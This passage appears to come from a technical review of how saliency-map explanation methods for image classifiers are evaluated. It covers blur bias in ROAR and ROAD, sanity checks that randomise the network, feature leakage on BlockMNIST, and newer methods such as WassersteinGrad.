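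| Test | Maximum filter | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

If blur made no difference, about half of the comparisons would have gone each way. The 81 comparisons aren't independent, because comparisons of the same map at 10% and 30% removal will usually have similar results, but the pattern is too lopsided to be due to chance.

The counts show only the direction of the change. Song and colleagues note that individual differences can be small and the filters worked best on CUB-200. Both filters were mild, so small changes in some scores aren't surprising. A small but consistent improvement can still change the ranking of methods with similar scores, as it did for InputIBA.

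Blurring raised scores slightly more consistently on ROAD than on ROAR, even though ROAD was supposed to be the more trustworthy test because it hides the shape of the mask. This fits with the bias of ROAD's neighbour fill toward connected masks.

### Why blur cannot add information

Song and colleagues argue that an improvement of this kind can't come from the map's having learned more about the network. The argument has four steps:

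1. Let Z stand for the network together with the method that explains it. A map A carries information about Z if, for the same image, a different network or method would have produced a different map.
2. A filter works on the finished map. It doesn't look at the image, the label or the network again.
3. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If Ã is the filtered map and x the image, then I(Z; Ã | x) ≤ I(Z; A | x).
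4. The tester computes the mask and the altered image from the filtered map and the original image, so these can't contain more information about Z either.

Accuracy in ROAR depends on a different quantity, I(x′; C), which is how much the altered image x′ reveals about the class C. The inequality does not limit how filtering changes this quantity. A filter can therefore improve the ROAR score by lowering I(x′; C), even while the map loses information about the network.

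Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with a two-pixel image. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is the value of the first pixel. Z is 1 or 2, also with equal probability and independently of the image. The map is (2, 1) if Z is 1 and (1, 2) if Z is 2, so anyone who sees the map knows Z.

The removal test then deletes the higher-ranked pixel by setting it to zero. When Z is 1, this deletes the first pixel. The remaining pixel is unrelated to the class, so a new network can only guess, with 50% accuracy. When Z is 2, the first pixel remains, and the network can read the class from it. Over both cases, the best possible accuracy is 75%.

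The processing step replaces the map (A₁, A₂) with (A₁ + A₂, A₁ + A₂ − ε), where ε is a small positive number. The two scores always add up to 3, so the result is always (3, 3 − ε), which contains no information about Z. But it always ranks the first pixel higher, so the test deletes the pixel that determines the class. Accuracy drops to 50%, the best possible ROAR score here.

The example is a little contrived, since the rule works only because it happens to favour the right pixel. If it subtracted ε from the first score instead, the test would always delete the second pixel, and accuracy would rise to 100%. The theorem shows that a map can score better while containing less information about the network, but not how often this happens. There is reason to expect it in photographs, because objects are connected and neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. Blurring a map therefore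 tends to produce masks that remove more of the evidence for the class, even though the blur uses no information about the network.

### When less information makes a better map

This theorem shows that a filter can't add information about the network, but a map with less information may still be a better explanation.

Suppose that every pixel of an object has a true importance of 1 and every background pixel has an importance of 0. A saliency method estimates these values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A given background pixel will outrank a given object pixel about 24% of the time. If each score is replaced with the average over a 3-by-3 square, the standard deviation of the errors falls to a third away from the object's outline, and a background pixel outranks an object pixel less than 2% of the time. The ranking becomes much more accurate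 even though the filter discards information.

Squaring a finished map is also processing in this sense, because it uses only the map and discards the signs. By the data processing inequality, a squared gradient map can't contain more information about the network than the signed one. Squaring still improved every base estimator's score in the 2019 experiment. The reason is defensible, since squaring stopped the ranking from putting strongly negative pixels last.

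Blurring cleans up the map if the speckle is error, but it exploits the test if the speckle accurately reflects the network. Researchers have not yet settled which is the case.

Some evidence from outside removal tests suggests that smoothing can help. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao (2022) found that smoothing finished maps significantly improved how well some methods located the relevant part of an image, though the effect differed between network designs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a later version of that work, also reports good results for smoothed Integrated Gradients. A plausible reason is that neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel when a filter averages them.

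The rectangle is therefore better evidence of a bias in ROAR than the theorem is, because its score was excellent even though there was no map to clean up and no network behind it. The filtering experiment contains some similar evidence. Song and colleagues list ten maps, two of which, the random ranking and the Sobel edge filter, don't use the network. The counts cover nine maps, so they include at least one of these two, with nine comparisons of its own. With the Gaussian filter, only five of the 81 ROAR comparisons failed to show an improvement, so in at least four cases blurring must have improved the score of a map that explains nothing.

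### Total variation and accuracy

Song and colleagues also compared different methods without any filtering. For each image collection and removal rate, they plotted the accuracy after retraining against the total variation of the masks and fitted a straight line. In every case, the line accounted for most of the variance in accuracy, from just over 80% to about 95% (R² from just over 0.8 to about 0.95). Someone could have predicted most of the ROAR ranking just from how connected each method's masks were, without knowing anything else about the method or the network.

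Each line is fitted to at most ten maps, so the R² values are uncertain. With ten maps, a measured R² of 0.83 is compatible with a true value from about 0.44 to 0.96. But the relationship appeared on all three collections and at all three removal rates, which strengthens the evidence for it.

It's less clear why blurry masks score well. The test might reward blur itself, or a ranking might score well because it finds the object, and its masks might be connected because objects are. A perfect object detector would produce masks with very low total variation and get an excellent ROAR score, but we wouldn't attribute that score to blur.

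Neither SmoothGrad squared after averaging nor SmoothGrad-Squared has negative values, so signs can't explain any difference between them. Song and colleagues included both methods, while Hooker and colleagues' table did not. The lines fit both points well, so if one method scores much better than the other, its masks are probably more connected too.

The toy model of random gradients from earlier, in which every pixel is independent of its neighbours, makes the same prediction with no blur in it at all. Suppose a tester deletes the top fifth of the pixels, which is also the object's share of the image:

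| Ranking | Share of object pixels deleted | Share of background pixels deleted | Neighbouring pairs split by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Mean of 15 maps, then squared | 46% | 14% | 29% |
| Mean of 15 squared maps (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Squaring before averaging cuts the total variation by a factor of about seven, only because it sorts the pixels more accurately. The mask becomes connected because the object is connected. In this model, accuracy would be strongly related to total variation, even though blur did not contribute to the result.

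A connected mask isn't enough for a good score either. A mask that deletes a solid block of sky has very low total variation but will hardly affect accuracy on most photographs of birds. The rectangle's results are averages over many positions, only some of which cover the bird.

### The Grad-CAM exception

Filtering gave inconclusive results for squared Grad-CAM maps on all three collections. This exception supports the case against ROAR more than it weakens it, because if blur improves the score, maps that are already smooth should gain little from filtering. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth because their resolution is so low. On ResNet-50, one cell of the 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, while the maximum filter reaches only one pixel in each direction, so it barely changes the masks.

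It does mean we can't tell from the experiment how much of Grad-CAM's own score comes from blur. Measuring that would require making its maps sharper without changing what they highlight, and no simple filter does that.

### Is SmoothGrad-Squared only blur?

Several results suggest that SmoothGrad-Squared does more than produce blobs in arbitrary places. The best evidence comes from KAR, the keeping test, which puts connected masks at a disadvantage, so arbitrary blobs should do badly on it. On Birdsnap, though, keeping the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest led to much higher accuracy than keeping a random tenth. Blocks in random places probably couldn't do that, since many of them would miss the bird altogether.

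The case is weaker on ImageNet, where SmoothGrad-Squared only matched random pixels in the keeping test. An arbitrary block might score worse, but nobody seems to have published that result.

Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also fit badly with the idea that blur alone determines the scores. In their ROAR test, a single Integrated Gradients map scored better than both of its squared averages. Blur could explain this only if the single map's masks were more connected, which seems unlikely because single maps are usually speckled.

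Song and colleagues believe that the bias affects all existing tests that alter the image and observe the output, and they know of no exceptions. Some dependence on the shape of the mask is probably universal, but the direction of the bias differs between tests. Running both ROAR and KAR therefore gives some protection against a map that scores well on one of them because of its shape.

Song and colleagues also ran much smaller experiments than the one they criticise. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are 32 by 32 pixels, so a 3-by-3 filter covers almost a tenth of the width. CUB-200 has larger photographs, but the networks for it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Hooker and colleagues started from random weights. Song and colleagues did not repeat the ImageNet experiment, where SmoothGrad-Squared beat random pixels by more than 50 points. Their results suggest that blur probably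 explains part of that gap, but there is no estimate of how much.

### Reporting blur and removing it

Song and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using ROAR but report total variation next to each score, so that readers can see whether a method did better than the smoothness of its masks would predict. A method far below the fitted line would deserve attention. However, the adjustment can be unfair. If a network uses a whole connected object, a faithful map will have low total variation, and correcting for this would penalize the map for being faithful.

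The "patch extraction" that a reviewer suggested in 2019 avoids that problem. The tester averages each map over squares of a fixed size and deletes whole squares, as Samek and colleagues did, so every method is tested on equally coarse pieces. The random control also deletes whole squares, which makes it much harder to beat. Some of the bias remains because the squares a map selects can still be adjacent, and the test can't measure detail smaller than a square.

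Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR), a variant from 2023, perturbs features of the image instead of deleting individual pixels. This leaves no mask of deleted pixels whose outline blur could improve. GOAR still retrains, so it is open to the objection that the new network may use different evidence from the network that the map explains.

### The control that is missing

Measuring how much of SmoothGrad-Squared's score comes from blur would require masks that are equally blurry but don't depend on the network. Random rectangles aren't a fair comparison because they are more connected than any real saliency mask.

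The tester could easily get an exact match by giving each photograph the mask that SmoothGrad-Squared produced for a different one. Across the whole collection, the swapped masks have the same areas, total variation and tendency to cover the centre as the originals, but they don't fit their new images. The shape of a mask can reveal the class, so swapping between classes would also remove that clue. Swapping only between photographs of the same class would keep more of it.

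A second set of masks should have the same area and total variation but lie on the object, using outlines that people have drawn by hand. This separates finding the object from explaining the network. The comparison has three informative outcomes:

| Accuracy after removing SmoothGrad-Squared's top pixels | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| About the same as with swapped masks | The score comes from blur and from the usual position of objects |
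| Lower than with swapped masks, about the same as with masks on the object | The average finds objects, but the score gives no sign that it found anything specific to the network |
| Lower than with masks on the object | The average finds the parts of the object that carry the most information about the class |

The KAR results on Birdsnap make the first outcome unlikely, at least for birds. Distinguishing between the other two is harder but matters more to anyone who wants an explanation, because a program without access to the network could produce the second. Testing the two sets of control masks at five removal rates, with five training runs at each rate, would take only 50 more runs per collection.

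## 2018 to 2026: tests that do not depend on deleting pixels

A program that finds objects without using the network can do well on a removal test, but it will fail a test that scrambles the network and checks whether the map changes. In other tests, the tester plants evidence at a known location in the image, or measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. VarGrad had a clear lead over SmoothGrad in 2019, but it does not have one in either of the two comparisons below that include it.

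### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues ran two checks of this kind. The first replaces the trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the top layer down or in one layer at a time, and compares the new map with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it matches more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only memorise these labels, so on new images it does no better than guessing. Its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

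Gradient and Grad-CAM maps passed both checks. SmoothGrad of the gradient also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided Backprop failed the first check. In one example, its map for a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray looked virtually the same after every weight was randomized. A doctor couldn't use such a map to tell whether the network had learned anything.

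Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of the bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by magnitude stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an average gradient. Suppose that difference is 0.9 for one pixel and 0.1 for another, and that two unrelated networks have random, normally distributed gradients. When the pixels are ranked by the magnitude of their attributions, the 0.9 pixel comes first in about 93% of networks, so the order matches between the two networks about 87% of the time. With signed attributions, the order matches only half the time, as expected by chance.

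That is a reason to be cautious about squared averages of Integrated Gradients. Squaring discards the signs, which were the part of the map that depended on the network. Averaging adds to the problem in this example, because the mean of 15 independent squares would rank the brighter pixel first almost every time, whatever the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad-Squared, so the strength of the effect in practice is unclear.

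Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can trace edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that applies one small filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. For example, a row of six pixels might have brightness 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and the filter might add a pixel's two neighbours and subtract three times the pixel itself. At the four inner pixels, the filter gives −1, 1, −5 and −3. The ReLUs set the negative values to zero, so only the second value contributes to the output. The gradient of the output is therefore 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0, which is non-zero only around the edge.

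### What passing fails to prove

Any map that passes would still pass if its ranking were reversed, so that the most important pixel came last, because the reversed map changes exactly as much as the original when someone scrambles the weights. A map made of random numbers also passes if the program that generates them uses the network's weights as its seed. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present the checks as a way to rule methods out.

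A faithful map can also fail the label check. The background of MNIST images is black everywhere, so a network that memorises random labels still has to use the strokes of the digits. A faithful map would therefore highlight the strokes whether the network was trained on random labels or correct ones. This objection applies less to the weight check, because a network with random weights has learned nothing.

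The checks and ROAR give conflicting results for the base estimators. Guided Backprop fails the weight check, but it got the best single ROAR score once its maps were squared and averaged. The failed check should count for more, because a map that hardly depends on the learned weights can't explain what the network learned.

### Planting the evidence

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) began with another retraining test. Its score, DiffROAR, is the accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels minus the accuracy after keeping the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. A random ranking scores zero on average. Mundhenk and colleagues' combined score is this difference summed over five rates.

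They ranked pixels by the magnitude of the gradient, so negative derivatives did not end up last. Ordinary ResNets still scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when less than about 40% of the pixels remained, so the sign issue can't be the only reason gradients do badly. Another reason may be that the largest gradients cluster together, which lowers the score when only a few pixels remain.

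Results were much better for networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes meant to fool it. With 20% of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10, three other network designs scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, and about 15 points after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues recognised that the retrained networks might not use the same evidence as the original, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the position of the evidence is known. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same pattern of lines in every image and gives no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

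The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their answers. A map of the pixels that determine the answer should therefore highlight the digit and leave the null block dark. The gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

### Why the empty block lights up

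The null block is where the digit appears in other images. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for this effect, in which the map for one image highlights places that matter in others. They tested this explanation by putting the digit at the top of every image, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

They also prove that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. Each input consists of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains a signal that gives the class, and all the blocks contain a little noise. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width that separate the classes by the largest possible margin. At least one such network has, for every input, a gradient of the same non-zero size on all of the first d/2 blocks and a gradient of zero on the rest. Its map shows which blocks can contain the signal,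 but not which one does. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way on inputs of ten numbers, but the theorem doesn't cover deep networks.

Averaging over noisy copies would not fix this kind of error. The smallest case has two pixels, one of which is +1 or −1 while the other is 0. The class is the sign of the non-zero pixel, and the network computes S = x₁ + x₂. At the image (1, 0), the methods give:

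| Method | Pixel with the signal | Empty pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 1 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 |

The leaked score is the same in every noisy copy, so averaging does not remove it. In a deeper network, a signed average might remove some leakage if the gradient on the null block changed sign between copies, but a squared average could not. Integrated Gradients gives the right answer here because the empty pixel equals the baseline. The null block in BlockMNIST contains bright lines, so some of its pixels would not match the baseline and would not be protected in this way.

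Whether leakage is an error depends on what the map is supposed to show. Drawing a digit in the null block would change the class score, and the gradient correctly reflects this. But a viewer who wants to know what the network used in this image would wrongly conclude that it relied on the pattern of lines. Shah and colleagues accept that the gradient's behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but object to it because it misleads viewers in this way.

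### Finding the right object in a computer-drawn scene

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* compares SmoothGrad and VarGrad on scenes with several simple objects. The network answers a question about one of them, such as its colour, and the test checks how well the map picks that object out. One measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total score that falls on the object. The other, rank accuracy, takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and counts the share that lie on it. Higher is better for both:

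| Measure | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy, object in question | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rank accuracy, object in question | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Mass accuracy, all objects | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Rank accuracy, all objects | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In the last two rows, every object in the scene counts as correct, because the network may need information about the others to identify the one the question is about. SmoothGrad is slightly ahead in every row, though it was far behind in ROAR.

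VarGrad did better when the object was large. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy was 0.64, against 0.58 for SmoothGrad. This fits the impression from the 2019 photographs that VarGrad tends to mark whole objects, which usually fill much more of a photograph than of a CLEVR scene.

The test also has a weakness, since it assumes that the network relies on the object in question. This is more likely if the comparison includes only questions that the network answers correctly, but the network could still use a shadow or reflection outside the object's outline, and a faithful map would then lose points.

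### Small changes made to alter the map

Rieger and Hansen's attack altered saliency maps by making tiny changes to the image. Shah and colleagues write that Dombrowski and colleagues traced this weakness to the geometry of neural networks in 2019, and that smoothing is one of the proposed defences.

It is possible to calculate how much protection averaging guarantees. Let G be the greatest length the gradient can have, and suppose the attacker moves the image by a distance d. The noisy copies of the old image and those of the new one come from two overlapping normal distributions. With unlimited copies, the SmoothGrad map can therefore change by at most

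2G × [2Φ(d/2σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is a tenth of the noise level σ, the limit is about 8% of G. A plain gradient has no such limit, because it can jump at the border between two linear pieces however small the step.

For photographs, the guarantee is much weaker than it looks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who imperceptibly changes each one by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, with values scaled from 0 to 1. That is ten times the noise level when σ = 0.15, and the formula gives a limit of 2G. Two gradients of length G can't differ by more than that, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Averaging may still make an attack harder, as it did in Yeh and colleagues' measurements of sensitivity, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

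A stable map can also be wrong. In the two-pixel example above, SmoothGrad gives the empty pixel the same score in every image, so no attack could change the map, but the map is always misleading. Shah and colleagues add that if a network's behaviour changes sharply between two nearly identical images, a correct explanation has to change too. Smoothing would then hide a fault the user ought to know about.

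### Does a smoothed map explain a different network?

A second paper led by Mehrpanah turns this worry into a measurement. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that smoothing replaces the network f with a smoother stand-in f̃ and explains that instead. They call the difference the explanation gap:

Gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx, taken over the training images

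The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For most other methods nobody can write down the stand-in, so Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the gap with the difference between the expected frequency of the method's map and that of the plain gradient's map. The expected frequency is the average of all the spatial frequencies in a map, weighted by their power, so it is higher for speckle than for broad patches.

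They measured it on 1,000 images for each network. The first network in the table is a small convolutional one trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the other two were trained on ImageNet itself. Each cell gives the expected frequency and then the gap, both multiplied by 10,000:

| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390, 0 | 0.263, 0 | 0.222, 0 |
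| SmoothGrad | 0.286, 0.104 | 0.247, 0.017 | 0.221, 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396, 0.007 | 0.253, 0.010 | 0.221, 0.001 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.300, 0.090 | 0.294, 0.031 | 0.222, 0 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% on the small network, by about 6% on ResNet-50 and by less than 1% on the transformer. If the measure is right, the objection is strongest for plain ReLU networks without skip connections and weak for the transformer. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both ImageNet networks.

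Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest smoothing the network itself. They replaced each ReLU in the small network with a rounded version, SoftPlus, and trained it from scratch:

SoftPlus(x) = ln(1 + e^(βx)) / β

A large β makes the curve almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β rounds the corner. With β = 0.9, the plain gradient's expected frequency was 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the ReLU network, and the gap was still zero. Adding SmoothGrad lowered the frequency only to 0.196.

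This is a good solution for someone about to train a network, but it doesn't explain one already in use. It may also reduce accuracy. ReLU networks learned faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network at a set accuracy to make the comparison fair. The comparison therefore can't show how accurate the two kinds would be after full training.

The substitute for the gap is a poor measure of faithfulness. A gradient map shifted sideways by 50 pixels could highlight the wrong object and still have a gap of zero, because shifting a map doesn't change its expected frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage. Guided Backprop also has a gap of zero on the transformer, presumably because it alters only ReLUs and this transformer has none, so its map is the same as the plain gradient.

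The definition also assumes that the gradient at the exact image is correct. On the flat part of the function that motivated Integrated Gradients, the gradient has a gap of zero even though it shows none of the input's effect on the output.

### In defence of the local average

SmoothGrad can be described without mentioning a stand-in network at all. Make many noisy copies of the image, record the original network's class score for each, and fit a straight-line formula, a + w·ε, that predicts the score from the noise. The weights w with the smallest mean squared error are

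w = average of ε × S(x + ε) / σ² = average of ∇S(x + ε)

The first expression is ordinary linear regression. The second follows from Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, and is SmoothGrad with unlimited copies. So SmoothGrad gives the best linear summary of how the original network responds to noise of that size. No map therefore has a lower infidelity than SmoothGrad when the tester adds the same kind of noise to the image.

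An example with one input shows what this is worth. Let S(x) = x + 0.1 × sin(100x), a steady rise with a fast ripple on top, and explain the point x = 0 with σ = 0.1. The gradient is 11, because the ripple happens to be at its steepest. SmoothGrad is 1. They predict these changes in the score:

| Size of step | True change | Gradient's prediction | SmoothGrad's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
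| 0.5 | 0.47 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is right for the tiny step and wrong by a factor of more than ten for the large one, while SmoothGrad is the other way round. Someone looking for the smallest change that would fool the network needs the gradient. A hospital that wants to know what would happen if it rescanned the patient with slightly different scanner noise needs something closer to SmoothGrad.

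The linear summary fits some networks better than others. In this example it accounts for two thirds of the variance in the score over the noisy copies, and the ripple accounts for the rest. In general, the unexplained variance is at most σ² times the sum of all the VarGrad scores. This follows from an inequality for normal distributions that bounds a function's variance by its gradient. A low VarGrad total is therefore a sign that the SmoothGrad map is a reliable local summary, so VarGrad can sensibly be used to check that map rather than as a map itself.

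The defence covers only signed SmoothGrad. It also assumes that the network's response to grainy copies is relevant to its response to a clean photograph, but if the network was trained on clean photographs, the grain may be unlike anything in its training data.

### When the noise moves the map

Pixel-by-pixel averaging is based on the assumption that noise changes pixels' scores but does not move the pattern. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that noise also moves the pattern. Suppose the maps for three noisy copies each have a single nonzero score of 1, at pixel 4 in the first map, pixel 5 in the second and pixel 6 in the third. Averaging gives each of these pixels a score of ⅓, whether or not the scores are squared first, so a sharp peak becomes a low, broad one.

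They give two reasons to expect such movement. Many convolutional networks use max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a small window and sends the gradient back only to that position, so a little noise can switch the gradient to a neighbouring position. Transformers use a layer called attention to select which parts of the input exchange information, and noise can change that selection.

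Essafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere over France one hour ahead. Repeatedly feeding its output back in extends the forecast to five hours. They mapped how much the west-to-east wind high in the atmosphere contributed to the predicted rain over Paris, on a grid with points about 2.5 km apart. At noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1%, the map's centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 km on average. The map's peak moved further, by up to about 32 km for the one-hour forecast and 115 km for the five-hour one.

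These figures don't prove that the pattern moves. If two neighbouring pixels both score 1, and noise changes the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, the centre of mass shifts by a quarter of a pixel, although each pixel has only become stronger or weaker. The highest point of a speckled map can also jump a long way when two distant peaks have similar heights. Max-pooling can't be the cause in this network, which shrinks its maps by another method. A useful control would apply random changes in strength to a fixed map and measure how far its centre moves.

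WassersteinGrad replaces the ordinary average with one that takes positions into account:

1. Compute the gradient map of each noisy copy.
2. Take absolute values and rescale each map so that its scores add up to 1, like a pile of sand of fixed weight.
3. Find the map that is closest to all the others, where distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into another. The cost of moving a grain is the square of the distance it travels.

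In the example with three peaks, the result is a single peak at pixel 5. That is better than a smear if one feature has shifted position. But if two copies have peaks at pixels 2 and 8 because the network uses two separate features, the result is again a peak at pixel 5, where neither copy had any score. A second version multiplies the result by the plain gradient, which restores the signs and would also remove a false peak where the gradient is zero.

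Essafouri and colleagues compared the methods on 100 cases of heavy rain, with 20 noisy copies each. The deletion score is a variant of ROAD. It measures how often, at removal rates from 1 to 15%, deleting the top-ranked points changes the forecast more than deleting random ones, so higher is better. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map, relative to the size of the noise, under seven random disturbances, and lower is better. These are the results for the existing methods:

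| Method | Deletion score, 1 hour | Deletion score, 5 hours | Sensitivity, 1 hour | Sensitivity, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.810 | 0.739 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| VarGrad | 0.809 | 0.740 | 0.024 | 0.058 |

The deletion scores don't reliably distinguish these methods. For the five-hour forecast, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and the version multiplied by the gradient scored 0.760, but the standard errors are about 0.017, so a lead of 0.005 over SmoothGrad is too small to be meaningful. VarGrad's low sensitivity may be partly due to the different scale of its scores. After Essafouri and colleagues rescaled all the maps to the same length, SmoothGrad was slightly steadier than VarGrad at both lead times.

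The clear gain is in stability. On the rescaled maps, WassersteinGrad was about 21 times less sensitive than SmoothGrad for the one-hour forecast, though it took about twice as long to compute. Some of the stability probably comes from blur, because one of the method's settings spreads the scores out to speed up the calculation. In a trial on 25 cases, the blurriest setting made the map almost six times steadier than the setting Essafouri and colleagues chose, while the deletion score hardly changed, at 0.848 against 0.851.
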